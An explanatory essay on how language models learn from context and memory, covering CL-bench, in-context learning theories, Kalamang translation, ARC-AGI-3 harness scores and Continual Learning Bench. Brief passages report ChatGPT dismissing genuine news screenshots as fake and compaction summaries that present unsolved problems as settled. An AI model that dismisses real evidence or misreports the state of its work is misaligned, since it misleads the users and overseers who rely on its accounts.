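These experiments mostly concern pages that contradict each other. ChatGPT's denials raise a different problem, in which the context contradicts what the model learned in training. Levante-EMV reports that some users gave ChatGPT screenshots of the news and that it dismissed them as fake. If those reports are accurate, a search might not have been enough, because ChatGPT had already dismissed evidence in its context.

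When given only correct pages, GPT-5.4-mini still got 29.2% of the questions wrong, which is a rough upper limit on how often its weights may have overridden the page. It could also have misread a table, or the reference answer could have been out of date. Hu and colleagues did not separate these causes.

Training a model to trust its context more would not be enough to fix this, because screenshots are easy to fake and most claims that a president has been captured are presumably false. A model that accepted whatever it was given would have got the Maduro question right, but it would also repeat the invented claims that did so much damage in the table. The model has to distinguish good evidence from bad, and filtering the pages first partly solves this. Filtering raised accuracy by 14.5 points when invented claims were present with their addresses, but lowered it by two or three points when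 the other pages were only outdated or off-target.

### What a search cannot find

Some information is unavailable to any search, most obviously facts that nobody has written down. Before Trump's announcement, a chatbot might have found reports of explosions in Caracas, but it could not have found a public confirmation of the capture. It should have answered that nobody had confirmed anything yet. Search can make this kind of answer less likely. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on questions that have an answer but made models worse at declining those that don't. Models declined more often when the results included evidence that the answer was unavailable, but nobody has published such evidence for most unknown facts.

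Other information exists in writing, but public search engines cannot find it. Examples include the plans for the raid, which were presumably in US military files on 2 January, as well as company records, sealed court documents and websites that block automated visitors. An organisation can connect a chatbot to its own files, but that only helps the people it gives access to. Some public facts also change too quickly for ordinary web search. Hu and colleagues left out share prices because they need a direct data feed.

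Skills are even harder to acquire through search. A search can find the manual for a piece of software, but the model may not be able to apply long, unfamiliar instructions, and the manual won't contain everything that someone learns by using the software. Records of past attempts helped the small model that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested, but no search could have found those records because they did not exist until the model had tried the tasks.

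## Learning invented rules from a prompt

CL-bench, a set of test tasks from February 2026, measures whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules from its context and apply them. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, used rules that were very unlikely to be in the model's training data. They put everything the model needed into its context, so it did not have to search for information.

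Experts invented the new material, altered real material, or used sources too obscure or recent for models to have learned much about. One context sets out the legal system of a fictional country, including precedents, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others describe new programming languages or game rules, or contain measurements in which the model has to find a pattern. The benchmark by Dou and colleagues has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria, or rubrics. The average input is 10,400 tokens and the longest is 65,000, so all of them fit easily in a current model's context window.

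A model solves a task only if its answer meets every criterion, and a task has 16.6 criteria on average. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and when people checked 100 of its verdicts, they found more than 90% accurate.

The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1%, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli teknoloji devinden çapıcı yapay zeka tespiti*, a Turkish news report. Nearly all of its successes therefore depended on information in the contexts.

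Models did best when the context resembled a reference manual. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on laws and regulations. When models had to find patterns in data or reason about a simulated environment, they solved an average of 11.8% of the tasks.

In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function. But the safe version it wrote left out the manual's mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. It met two of the four criteria and so failed the task.

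### Near misses and later scores

All-or-nothing scoring makes the results look worse than counting individual criteria would. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but solved 22.6% of the tasks. If it had an independent 76% chance of meeting each criterion, it would solve about 1% of tasks with 17 criteria, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

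Zhong and colleagues describe most of the failures as near misses, which seems generous. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by exactly one criterion, and these make up only about a fifth of its failures. Counting them as solved would raise its score to about 37%.

About three quarters of the criteria missed in those 281 tasks concerned rules that the user's question didn't mention, though nearly all of these rules could be found in the context. For example, a user might ask for a list of anomalies in a log, while a rule elsewhere in the context requires a particular warning label whenever a reserved number is missing. A model fails if it finds the missing number but omits the label.

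Zhong and colleagues therefore had the model list the rules its answer must follow, write a draft, check the draft against the list and fix any violations. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1%. When they used a list from a different task instead, the score fell below its original level, and a general self-review with the same computing power produced no gain. Twelve existing methods for finding information or correcting answers each added less than one percentage point. The model could identify most of the rules when told to, but didn't reliably do so otherwise.

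*From Context to Skills* (2026) got a similar gain by turning each context into written skills for the model to use. Two tracking sites, AnotherWrapper (2026) and LLM Stats' *CL-bench*, list scores for newer Chinese models but give little detail about the tests.

| Model and method | Tasks solved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, listing and checking the rules | 28.1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1, with skills drawn from the context | 25.8% | *From Context to Skills* |
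| Hy3 | 23.8% | AnotherWrapper |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 23.7% | Dou and colleagues |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.5% | LLM Stats |

Tencent developed both Hy3 and the benchmark, so Hy3's score should be read with some caution. None of these sources gives a score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's latest Gemini models. The best models of late 2026 may score much higher than 28.1%.

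The choice of grader can also change scores greatly. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the grader, and GPT-5.4 solved only 3.7% of the tasks. The paper attributes the low score mainly to formatting errors and possibly to stricter grading. Scores from different graders therefore aren't comparable. Scores from *Continual Learning Bench* aren't comparable either, because it is a separate benchmark, also called CL-Bench, that tests whether systems improve with experience.

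Everyday material seems to be at least as hard. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tested ten models on contexts such as group chats and fragmented personal records. The best model solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%.

### How a frozen model can learn from its context

What a frozen model takes from the laws of a fictional country exists only in temporary numbers that it calculates from the context. The most important step is attention, in which the model compares the current token with the tokens before it and collects information from those that match. It calculates a list of numbers called a query, $q$, for the current token, and a key, $k_i$, and a value, $v_i$, for each token it can look at. Leaving out a scaling constant, the result is:

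$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

A key that matches the query better gets a larger share $a_i$, so its value contributes more. Training fixes how the model turns tokens into queries, keys and values, but the shares depend on the context. The same weights can therefore produce different behaviour after different prompts.

#### Copying circuits

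A model has many attention units, called heads, which can work together. Suppose a context contains the invented term "Veldran writ", and each word is one token. One head marks "writ" as the token that comes after "Veldran". When "Veldran" appears again, another head, called an induction head, finds the token with that mark and makes "writ" more probable as the next word. The two heads can do this with words that never appeared together in training.

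Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together.

Later experiments on larger models support a more limited role for induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled a small share of the heads in two models, of 8 and 20 billion weights. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing. But in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared 12 models and found that learning a task from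 a few examples depended more on other heads, which encode the task as a whole. Many of those had started out as induction heads. Neither study explains how a model decides a legal case under invented laws, which takes much more than completing a pattern.

#### Choosing between possible rules

Another account describes what the model calculates and leaves open which heads do it. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that a model uses the context to work out which of the patterns from its training applies. In terms of possible rules $r$:

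$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{context}) = \sum_r P(\text{answer}\mid r)\,P(r\mid\text{context})$$

Suppose a model has learned two rules, "add one" and "double", and "add one" was four times as common in training. The prompt contains the pair (1, 2) and the query 3. Both rules fit the pair, so the model gives 4 a probability of 80% and 6 a probability of 20%. Adding the pair (2, 4) to the prompt rules out "add one", so the answer becomes 6.

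Xie and colleagues proved that this can happen under certain assumptions and showed similar behaviour in small models trained on artificial text. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) provides some support from real language models. Performance barely fell when the researchers replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. The models seem to have used the examples to identify which familiar task to do and what the answers should look like, not to learn how to do the task.

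In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels so that positive reviews counted as negative. Large models often followed the reversed labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. This doesn't refute the Bayesian account, since enough examples can outweigh a strong expectation.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the Bayesian account more directly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* If a Bayesian learner's own predictions are added to its examples, its later predictions should stay the same on average. The language models' predictions drifted, so the Bayesian account is at best an approximation for them.

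#### Training inside a single answer

A third account compares in-context learning to a small round of training. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) can show how this works. Suppose a program has to fit the rule $y = wx$, starting with $w = 0$ and using half the sum of the squared errors as its penalty:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - wx_i)^2$$

At $w = 0$, the slope of the penalty is $-(1\times2 + 2\times4) = -10$. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, moves the weight against the slope. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is $0 - 0.2\times(-10) = 2$. For the query 3, the rule gives $2\times3 = 6$.

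Linear attention, a simplified form without the exponentials or the division, gives the same answer without storing a new weight. The first number in each pair serves as the key and the second as the value:

$$0.2\left[(3\times1)\times2 + (3\times2)\times4\right] = 0.2\,(6+24) = 6$$

The two calculations multiply and add the same numbers in a different order, so they give the same answer for any set of pairs and any step size. That answer is correct here only because the step size suits these pairs. With a step size of 0.1, both calculations would give 3.

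Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved this equivalence in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). They also found that small linear-attention models trained on such problems arrived at nearly the same calculation by themselves. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues found in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2023) that small models' predictions closely matched those of standard methods for fitting a line.

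The match is much less certain for real language models. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average of the values, so with the same pairs it gives about 3.9 and can never exceed 4. Later layers might correct this, but the simple proof no longer applies. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that putting examples in the context of Meta's LLaMA-7B changed its predictions in different ways than training it on them did.

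These accounts could all be partly right, because an induction head could be one component of a model that behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner. None of them yet explains how a large model applies a long set of written rules.

### New meanings that models fail to use

A model can also pick up new information from its context without being able to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* by giving ordinary words new meanings. They placed unrelated words such as "city" and "wing" on a grid, then showed the model only a long sequence of words generated by moving at random between neighbouring squares.

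As the sequence gets longer, the model's internal numbers for neighbouring words become more alike, and their arrangement starts to resemble the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this earlier finding in four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, then tested whether the models could use the grid.

In one test, the models had to continue the sequence with a word from a neighbouring square. They did this reliably when the sequence was at the start of their own reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message. Their internal numbers reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

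The other test required the model to combine the grid with a new rule. After the sequence, the prompt gave examples in which each word led to the word two squares below it, and the model had to apply that rule to another word. On a grid of four by four squares, the open models were right about 40% of the time, and did about as well when the rule was one square down. Picking a word that had appeared next to the given one would score 33% on the one-square rule. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%. Those models could learn the rule from examples, which means that much of the difficulty lay in using the grid.

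Lepori and colleagues also tried four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Some did fairly well when the words were on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given the coordinates, both Gemini models were right nearly every time. When asked to describe the structure behind a sequence, they often recognised a grid of the right size.

Lepori and colleagues call the encoded grid "inert", meaning that the model has the information but doesn't use it. A simpler explanation may be that words from neighbouring squares appear next to each other in the sequence, and attention mixes information between nearby words. That alone could make the words' internal numbers similar without giving the model a usable map. The experiments don't rule this out. Under either explanation, a researcher can find a pattern inside a model that the model can't reliably apply.

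Zhong and colleagues found a similar gap with written rules. When told to list the rules in a CL-bench context, GPT-5.1 covered 94.4% of the relevant criteria, but it often broke the same rules when it answered directly. Listing the rules first helped it follow them. Written reasoning was less consistently useful on the grid tasks. Removing it made Gemini 2.5 Pro do worse but sometimes made the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash do better.

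### Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

The best-known evidence that models can learn a complex subject from a prompt comes from tests on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models material from a linguist's grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters it shared with a reference translation. The models' best scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0.

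Those models could take in only part of the book at a time. In 2024, Google put the whole grammar, the word list and the sentences into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Google's report *Gemini 1.5*, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Many people took this as proof that a frozen model could learn a language by reading a grammar.

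Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) tested that interpretation in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They separated the book's translated example sentences from its explanations of grammar and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. They got comparable results by fine-tuning an ordinary translation model on translated sentences. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical or labelling the parts of words.

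The models did learn something from the book, since they could not have got Kalamang vocabulary from anywhere else. But they learned mostly from sentence pairs that they could match and recombine. A person can read that a verb changes its ending in a certain situation and apply this to a new verb. The experiments found no good evidence that the models did this when translating. These are 2024 models, however, and GPT-5.1's results on CL-bench show that a newer model can apply at least some rules from a written explanation.

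### The limits of long contexts

Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in the whole grammar because its context was large enough. But Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context* that a model that accepts a long input can't necessarily use it well. On CL-bench, models solved fewer tasks as the input got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined the most, by more than 20% between the shortest and longest inputs.

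Length may not be the only cause, because the CL-bench tasks that require models to find patterns in data or reason about simulations have the longest inputs on average and are also the hardest for models. A fair test would keep the task the same and change only the amount of text around it.

The context can also fill up during a long job. The harness can then replace the earlier text with a summary, a process developers call compaction. Pan (2026) tested compaction in *CompAct-Bench*, using jobs that a model had completed successfully. Pan stopped each job partway, had a model compress the earlier context, and let the original model continue. Claude and GPT models wrote the best summaries, but success rates still fell substantially when the summaries had to be very short.

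Some summaries left out necessary information. Others changed it, for example by presenting an unsolved problem as settled, which led the model to make bad decisions later. A model can therefore learn a rule correctly at the start of a job and have a wrong version of it by the end. Even a correct version is lost when the conversation ends, unless the system keeps notes.

### Learning or selecting

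Some researchers argue that a prompt only selects an ability the model gained in training, so the model doesn't learn from the prompt. The experiment with random labels supports this view, since the models did almost as well with those labels as with correct ones. The Kalamang results partly support it too, because matching translated sentences is a general skill that a model can use with any language.

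The argument is weaker for CL-bench. A model could not work out what the courts of a fictional country have decided just by selecting among its existing abilities. GPT-5.1's score rose from below 1% to 23.7% when it had the contexts, so it must have taken new information from them and used it. Dou and colleagues describe this as combining new knowledge with reasoning the model already had. That seems right, and a lawyer does the same when applying existing skills to a new law.

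It is harder to establish whether a model can learn a new kind of rule. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small models to fit lines like the one in the example above, but with more variables. Models that had seen only a few different rules in training treated each new problem as if it followed one of those rules. Models trained on enough different rules could solve problems with rules they had never seen, and did so much better than if they had only chosen among the rules from training.

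The difference between learning and selecting is therefore partly a matter of how many rules the model can choose from. A model that can only choose between "add one" and "double" is selecting. If it can instead find any multiplier from two examples, it is fitting a line, which most people would call learning from data. But its assumption that the answer is a line still comes from training, and it would do badly if the examples followed a curve.

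CL-bench can't show how far language models can go beyond the kinds of rules they have seen, because its invented laws and programming languages resemble real ones. The models' low scores on finding patterns in data suggest that they have more trouble discovering a rule than using one that is written down, though the pattern-finding tasks also have longer inputs. In the Kalamang and CL-bench tasks, a frozen model can learn new facts and some new rules from its context, but it depends on training for the methods it uses to learn them.

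## Unfamiliar games and long runs of related jobs

The models that took CL-bench were given the rules in writing. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from March 2026, players are told neither the rules nor the goal and have to discover both by trying actions and watching the results.

### Finding the rules by playing

The ARC Prize Foundation describes the format of its benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking on a cell. The grid contains no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A language model receives the grid as text and is told in its prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

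One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to work out how to get through it, what happens in a fight and how the patrols move. Every game has several levels, which share basic rules but add new objects or constraints. *VISTA* (2026) points out that a system therefore has to carry what it has learned from one level to the next.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes to finish it:

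$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the system's number of actions and $h$ is roughly the median for the people who finished the level. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 50, it scores 4%, and the official test stops it there. The maximum is 115%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. A system that finishes all five with twice as many actions as people scores 25%.

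ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. The foundation accepted only games that met this standard. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

### The rise from 0.5% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best verified score, 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. This was a record at the time, but the comparison does not cover later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

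These scores come from 55 hidden games played through ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model has to decide what to write down for later turns. The harness gives every model the same basic interface, so most of the rise has to come from the models. They may have become better at working out unfamiliar games, or they may have had more practice with similar ones.

Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump, but The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible factor. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, in which a system infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own number codes for the colours, though its prompt didn't mention them. For ARC-AGI-3, a company could use a model to generate thousands of similar games and train on the solutions.

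To make training on lookalike games less useful, the foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones. A model trained this way would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game, but it might start with a good idea of what kinds of rules to look for. A person who has played many video games has the same advantage.

Some of the early difficulty may also have come from reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than AI systems on these versions. But five games is a small sample, and the text versions could not match the originals exactly because some of the puzzles are about space.

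### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize also tested Astra with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context, and Astra scored up to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared this score with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

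OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters so much. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 40 grids fit. People need about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33, so a system could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

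OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning from one turn to the next and using compaction to summarise old messages instead of dropping them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The new score can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 30.2%, which The Decoder described it as beating, because Opus 5 got that score on the hidden games, which are harder.

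The Provider Adapter makes the same two changes. The table shows Astra's scores on the hidden games at each setting for reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With no reasoning, the adapter should have little or nothing to keep from one turn to the next, but it still raised the score by more than 60 points. This suggests that compaction accounts for much of the difference, at least in that row. ARC Prize did not test the two settings separately, so this is only an inference.

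The Provider Adapter differs from a harness built for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built such a harness using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The retained reasoning and compaction settings, which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex, contain no information about how to play the games.

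#### Where the adaptation happened

Astra had the same weights in both columns of the table. It held what it learned about a game in its context, and it did much better when the harness preserved more of that context. But the harness alone can't explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings on easier games. Astra's training must have made it much better at finding rules or at using a record of its own earlier work.

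Its notes give some idea of how. In a game called s5i5, where the player clicks on controls to change the lengths of coloured parts, Astra invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for tu93. It began with one for getting through the maze, then added programs for fights and patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. The game thus served as a verifier, since the comparison would reveal a wrong idea about the rules.

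ARC Prize, using its own measure, concludes that Astra has passed human level. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected that AI systems that could finish the games would still need many more actions than people. It now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

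However, Astra cost far more than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid the testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

OpenAI claims that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize agrees that the result is a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real problems. The foundation still thinks a general intelligence should solve the games with the standard harness, so it will report both kinds of score. Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

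That position seems sensible, because the standard harness shows how well a model selects what to write down when it will lose the rest, while the adapter shows what a customer with OpenAI's tools would get. Both preserve Astra's notes or reasoning only within one game.

### Whether earlier jobs help with later ones

Most useful work involves related tasks, and people should improve with practice. An analyst who queries the same database every day, for example, should become faster at it. *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether AI systems improve in this way, using six sequences with 301 tasks in total. The systems look for free channels in radio scans, fix bugs in two code libraries, estimate survival from a fictional disease, query a database, play poker and forecast furniture sales.

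The database sequence has 40 questions about product reviews. The column names are abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A correct answer scores one minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores zero. A system that remembers where the prices are can skip several queries on the next question.

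A high reward could simply mean that the model is good at databases. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier tasks and once starting afresh each time. They divided the difference by the most that memory could have added:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. Using Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code averaged 0.551 on the database questions with its memory and 0.205 without it. Its gain was 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or 43.6%.

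The table gives averages over all six sequences for seven of the 12 systems. "Plain context" means keeping the whole history in the context. In this table, reward compares each system with GPT-5.4 starting afresh, so reward reflects the model's skill as well as what it learned. Cost is for one full run.

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
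| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |

The paper concludes that plain context outperforms systems designed to manage memory. This is true of the notepad and ACE, but not clearly of Mem0, which matched plain context's gain with the same model at almost the same cost. On the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, where the figures differ somewhat, Mem0 leads plain context by 22.4% to 18.9%. The paper's margins of error are also wide, at 9.1 points either way for plain context with GPT-5.4.

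Plain context also benefits from the short sequences. The longest has 120 tasks, so a system can keep much of its history in context, perhaps all of it. Over months of work it could not, and it would need some form of memory outside the context.

The best gain, 25.4%, is measured against a maximum that nobody could reach. On the database questions, reaching it would require answering all 40 correctly, including the first, without any exploratory queries. Human scores for some of the tasks are still in progress, so it isn't known how much a person would gain. The 12 systems use models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and none of them changes its weights.

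### How notes carry information from one job to the next

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes forms of external memory that are already common, such as chat apps that summarise past conversations into a profile of the user and coding agents that read a file about a project at the start of each session. Most of these systems follow the same five steps: record, summarise, store, select and read back.

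In the example of the database prices, the **record** of the first question might include the queries, their results and whether the answer was right. Feedback on whether the answer was right is often missing or vague. In the sales sequence, systems got a single score for 75 forecasts, which did not show which ones were wrong. After a score of 0.945, one system decided that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast almost no growth for five years. When the score fell slightly to 0.936, it decided that it had predicted too few and forecast growth of about 16% a year, though it had little evidence for either change.

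Next, the model has to **summarise** the record in a useful note. The note "electronics prices are in cents" is correct, but "prices are in cents" would make later answers about office products wrong by a factor of 100. *Continual Learning Bench* mentions such false generalisations as one way memory made results worse.

Systems differ most in how they store notes. With the notepad, the model updates its notes on every turn, and the harness includes them in the next turn. Mem0 extracts separate memories at each step. ACE (agentic context engineering) keeps a playbook of short entries. After each job, the model reviews what worked and what failed, then adds or revises some entries and leaves the others alone. This is meant to preserve details that would disappear if the model kept rewriting the whole text.

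ACE had the highest reward on the bug fixes, although most of that reward did not come from its memory. On the radio scans, its playbook added almost nothing, while plain context with the same model more than doubled the reward. General lessons may be less useful there than an exact list of frequencies.

A stored note can also go out of date. Halfway through the database questions, the researchers add a new column with updated electronics prices but leave the old column in place. A system that follows its old note will get the wrong price and no error message. The researchers found that leading systems often kept using early conclusions even after feedback that their answers were incorrect.

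When a new job begins, the system has to select from its notes. Mem0 picks the ten that seem most relevant to the current step. Picking more would make it less likely to miss something, but would also put more irrelevant text in the context.

A system can still fail at the final step, which is to **read back** the notes. In the disease sequence, one system had seen data on family history and test scores in earlier studies. The fifteenth study lacked these variables, so the system needed the earlier data to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 groups of patients. It rejected the definitions of these groups as belonging to a different study, and gave the same three numbers for all 28. Lepori and colleagues found a similar problem within a single prompt, where models did not use information they had.

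In the poker sequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with a notepad than without one. Over 120 hands, it won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) when it treated each hand separately, 115 with a notepad, and 340 with the full history in its context. The opponent's style changed four times, so notes about one style may have misled the model about the next. The full history would have let it look at the latest hands directly.

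### The dispute over whether notes are enough

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Transformer reports that he considers it a major obstacle to general intelligence and does not expect a solution in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later.

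Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, claimed in August 2025 that he had some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". Both work for a company that would benefit if investors and customers believed them, though they may have seen results that outsiders have not.

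Others think the problem doesn't need its own solution. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform the world even without continual learning. The *Overhang* essay compares this view to aviation. Engineers built aeroplanes without copying how birds flap their wings, and large contexts and good notes might likewise do the job of human memory without working the same way.

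The essay also gives two reasons to doubt this. Long contexts have limits, and a frozen model may only be able to recombine concepts it already has, whereas training could give it new ones.

The ARC-AGI-3 results support the optimists more than the sceptics. With retained reasoning and compaction, which are general tools, a frozen model learned the rules of nearly every hidden game. But each game is short, and its rules don't change. *Continual Learning Bench* comes closer to measuring what concerns Patel, because, as Transformer points out, learning gradually on the job is a large part of what makes human workers valuable. Even short sequences of related jobs caused problems in that benchmark. Testing Astra on the same sequences would give much better evidence than either result, since its skill with notes in the games might or might not carry over to work where old notes become wrong.

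Douglas's prediction is hard to check because "satisfying" could mean many things. If it means a released model whose weights keep learning as people use it, the prediction had not come true for Anthropic's models by mid-November 2026, since the company promises not to change the weights behind a model ID. If a model that adapts by keeping good notes also counts, the games show great progress within a single session, but there is no comparable result for long runs of work. *Continual Learning Bench* calls the problem open. It tested older models, so its results don't rule out that newer ones do much better, but the public evidence so far does not show that Douglas was right.

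## Writing monthly Wikipedia changes into a model's weights

The systems that learned from games and database questions kept their weights frozen. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compares that approach with training the weights. The researchers collected facts that differed between consecutive copies of Wikipedia, dated 20 November 2025 and the first day of each of the next three months. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to learn these changes in three stages while retaining a set of facts that had stayed the same throughout.

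Writing new facts into a model's weights is hard because the model also has to keep the facts that haven't changed. When Ternus replaced Cook, Apple's chief executive changed but its headquarters did not. In a database, someone could make that update by editing one entry. In a language model, many facts share the same weights, so learning one can damage others.

### Forgetting with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and calculates its answer as $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 2. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 3. With both weights at 1, the model gets A right but outputs 1 for B.

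If the developer now trains the model on B alone, the penalty is:

$$L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - w_1)^2$$

B multiplies the second weight by zero, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The model now gets B right, but its answer for A has gone from 2 to 4, an example of catastrophic forgetting.

The model could have done both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) give the right answer to each. But nothing in B's data indicates that $w_2$ should fall, so training on B doesn't lower it.

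### Remedies and their costs

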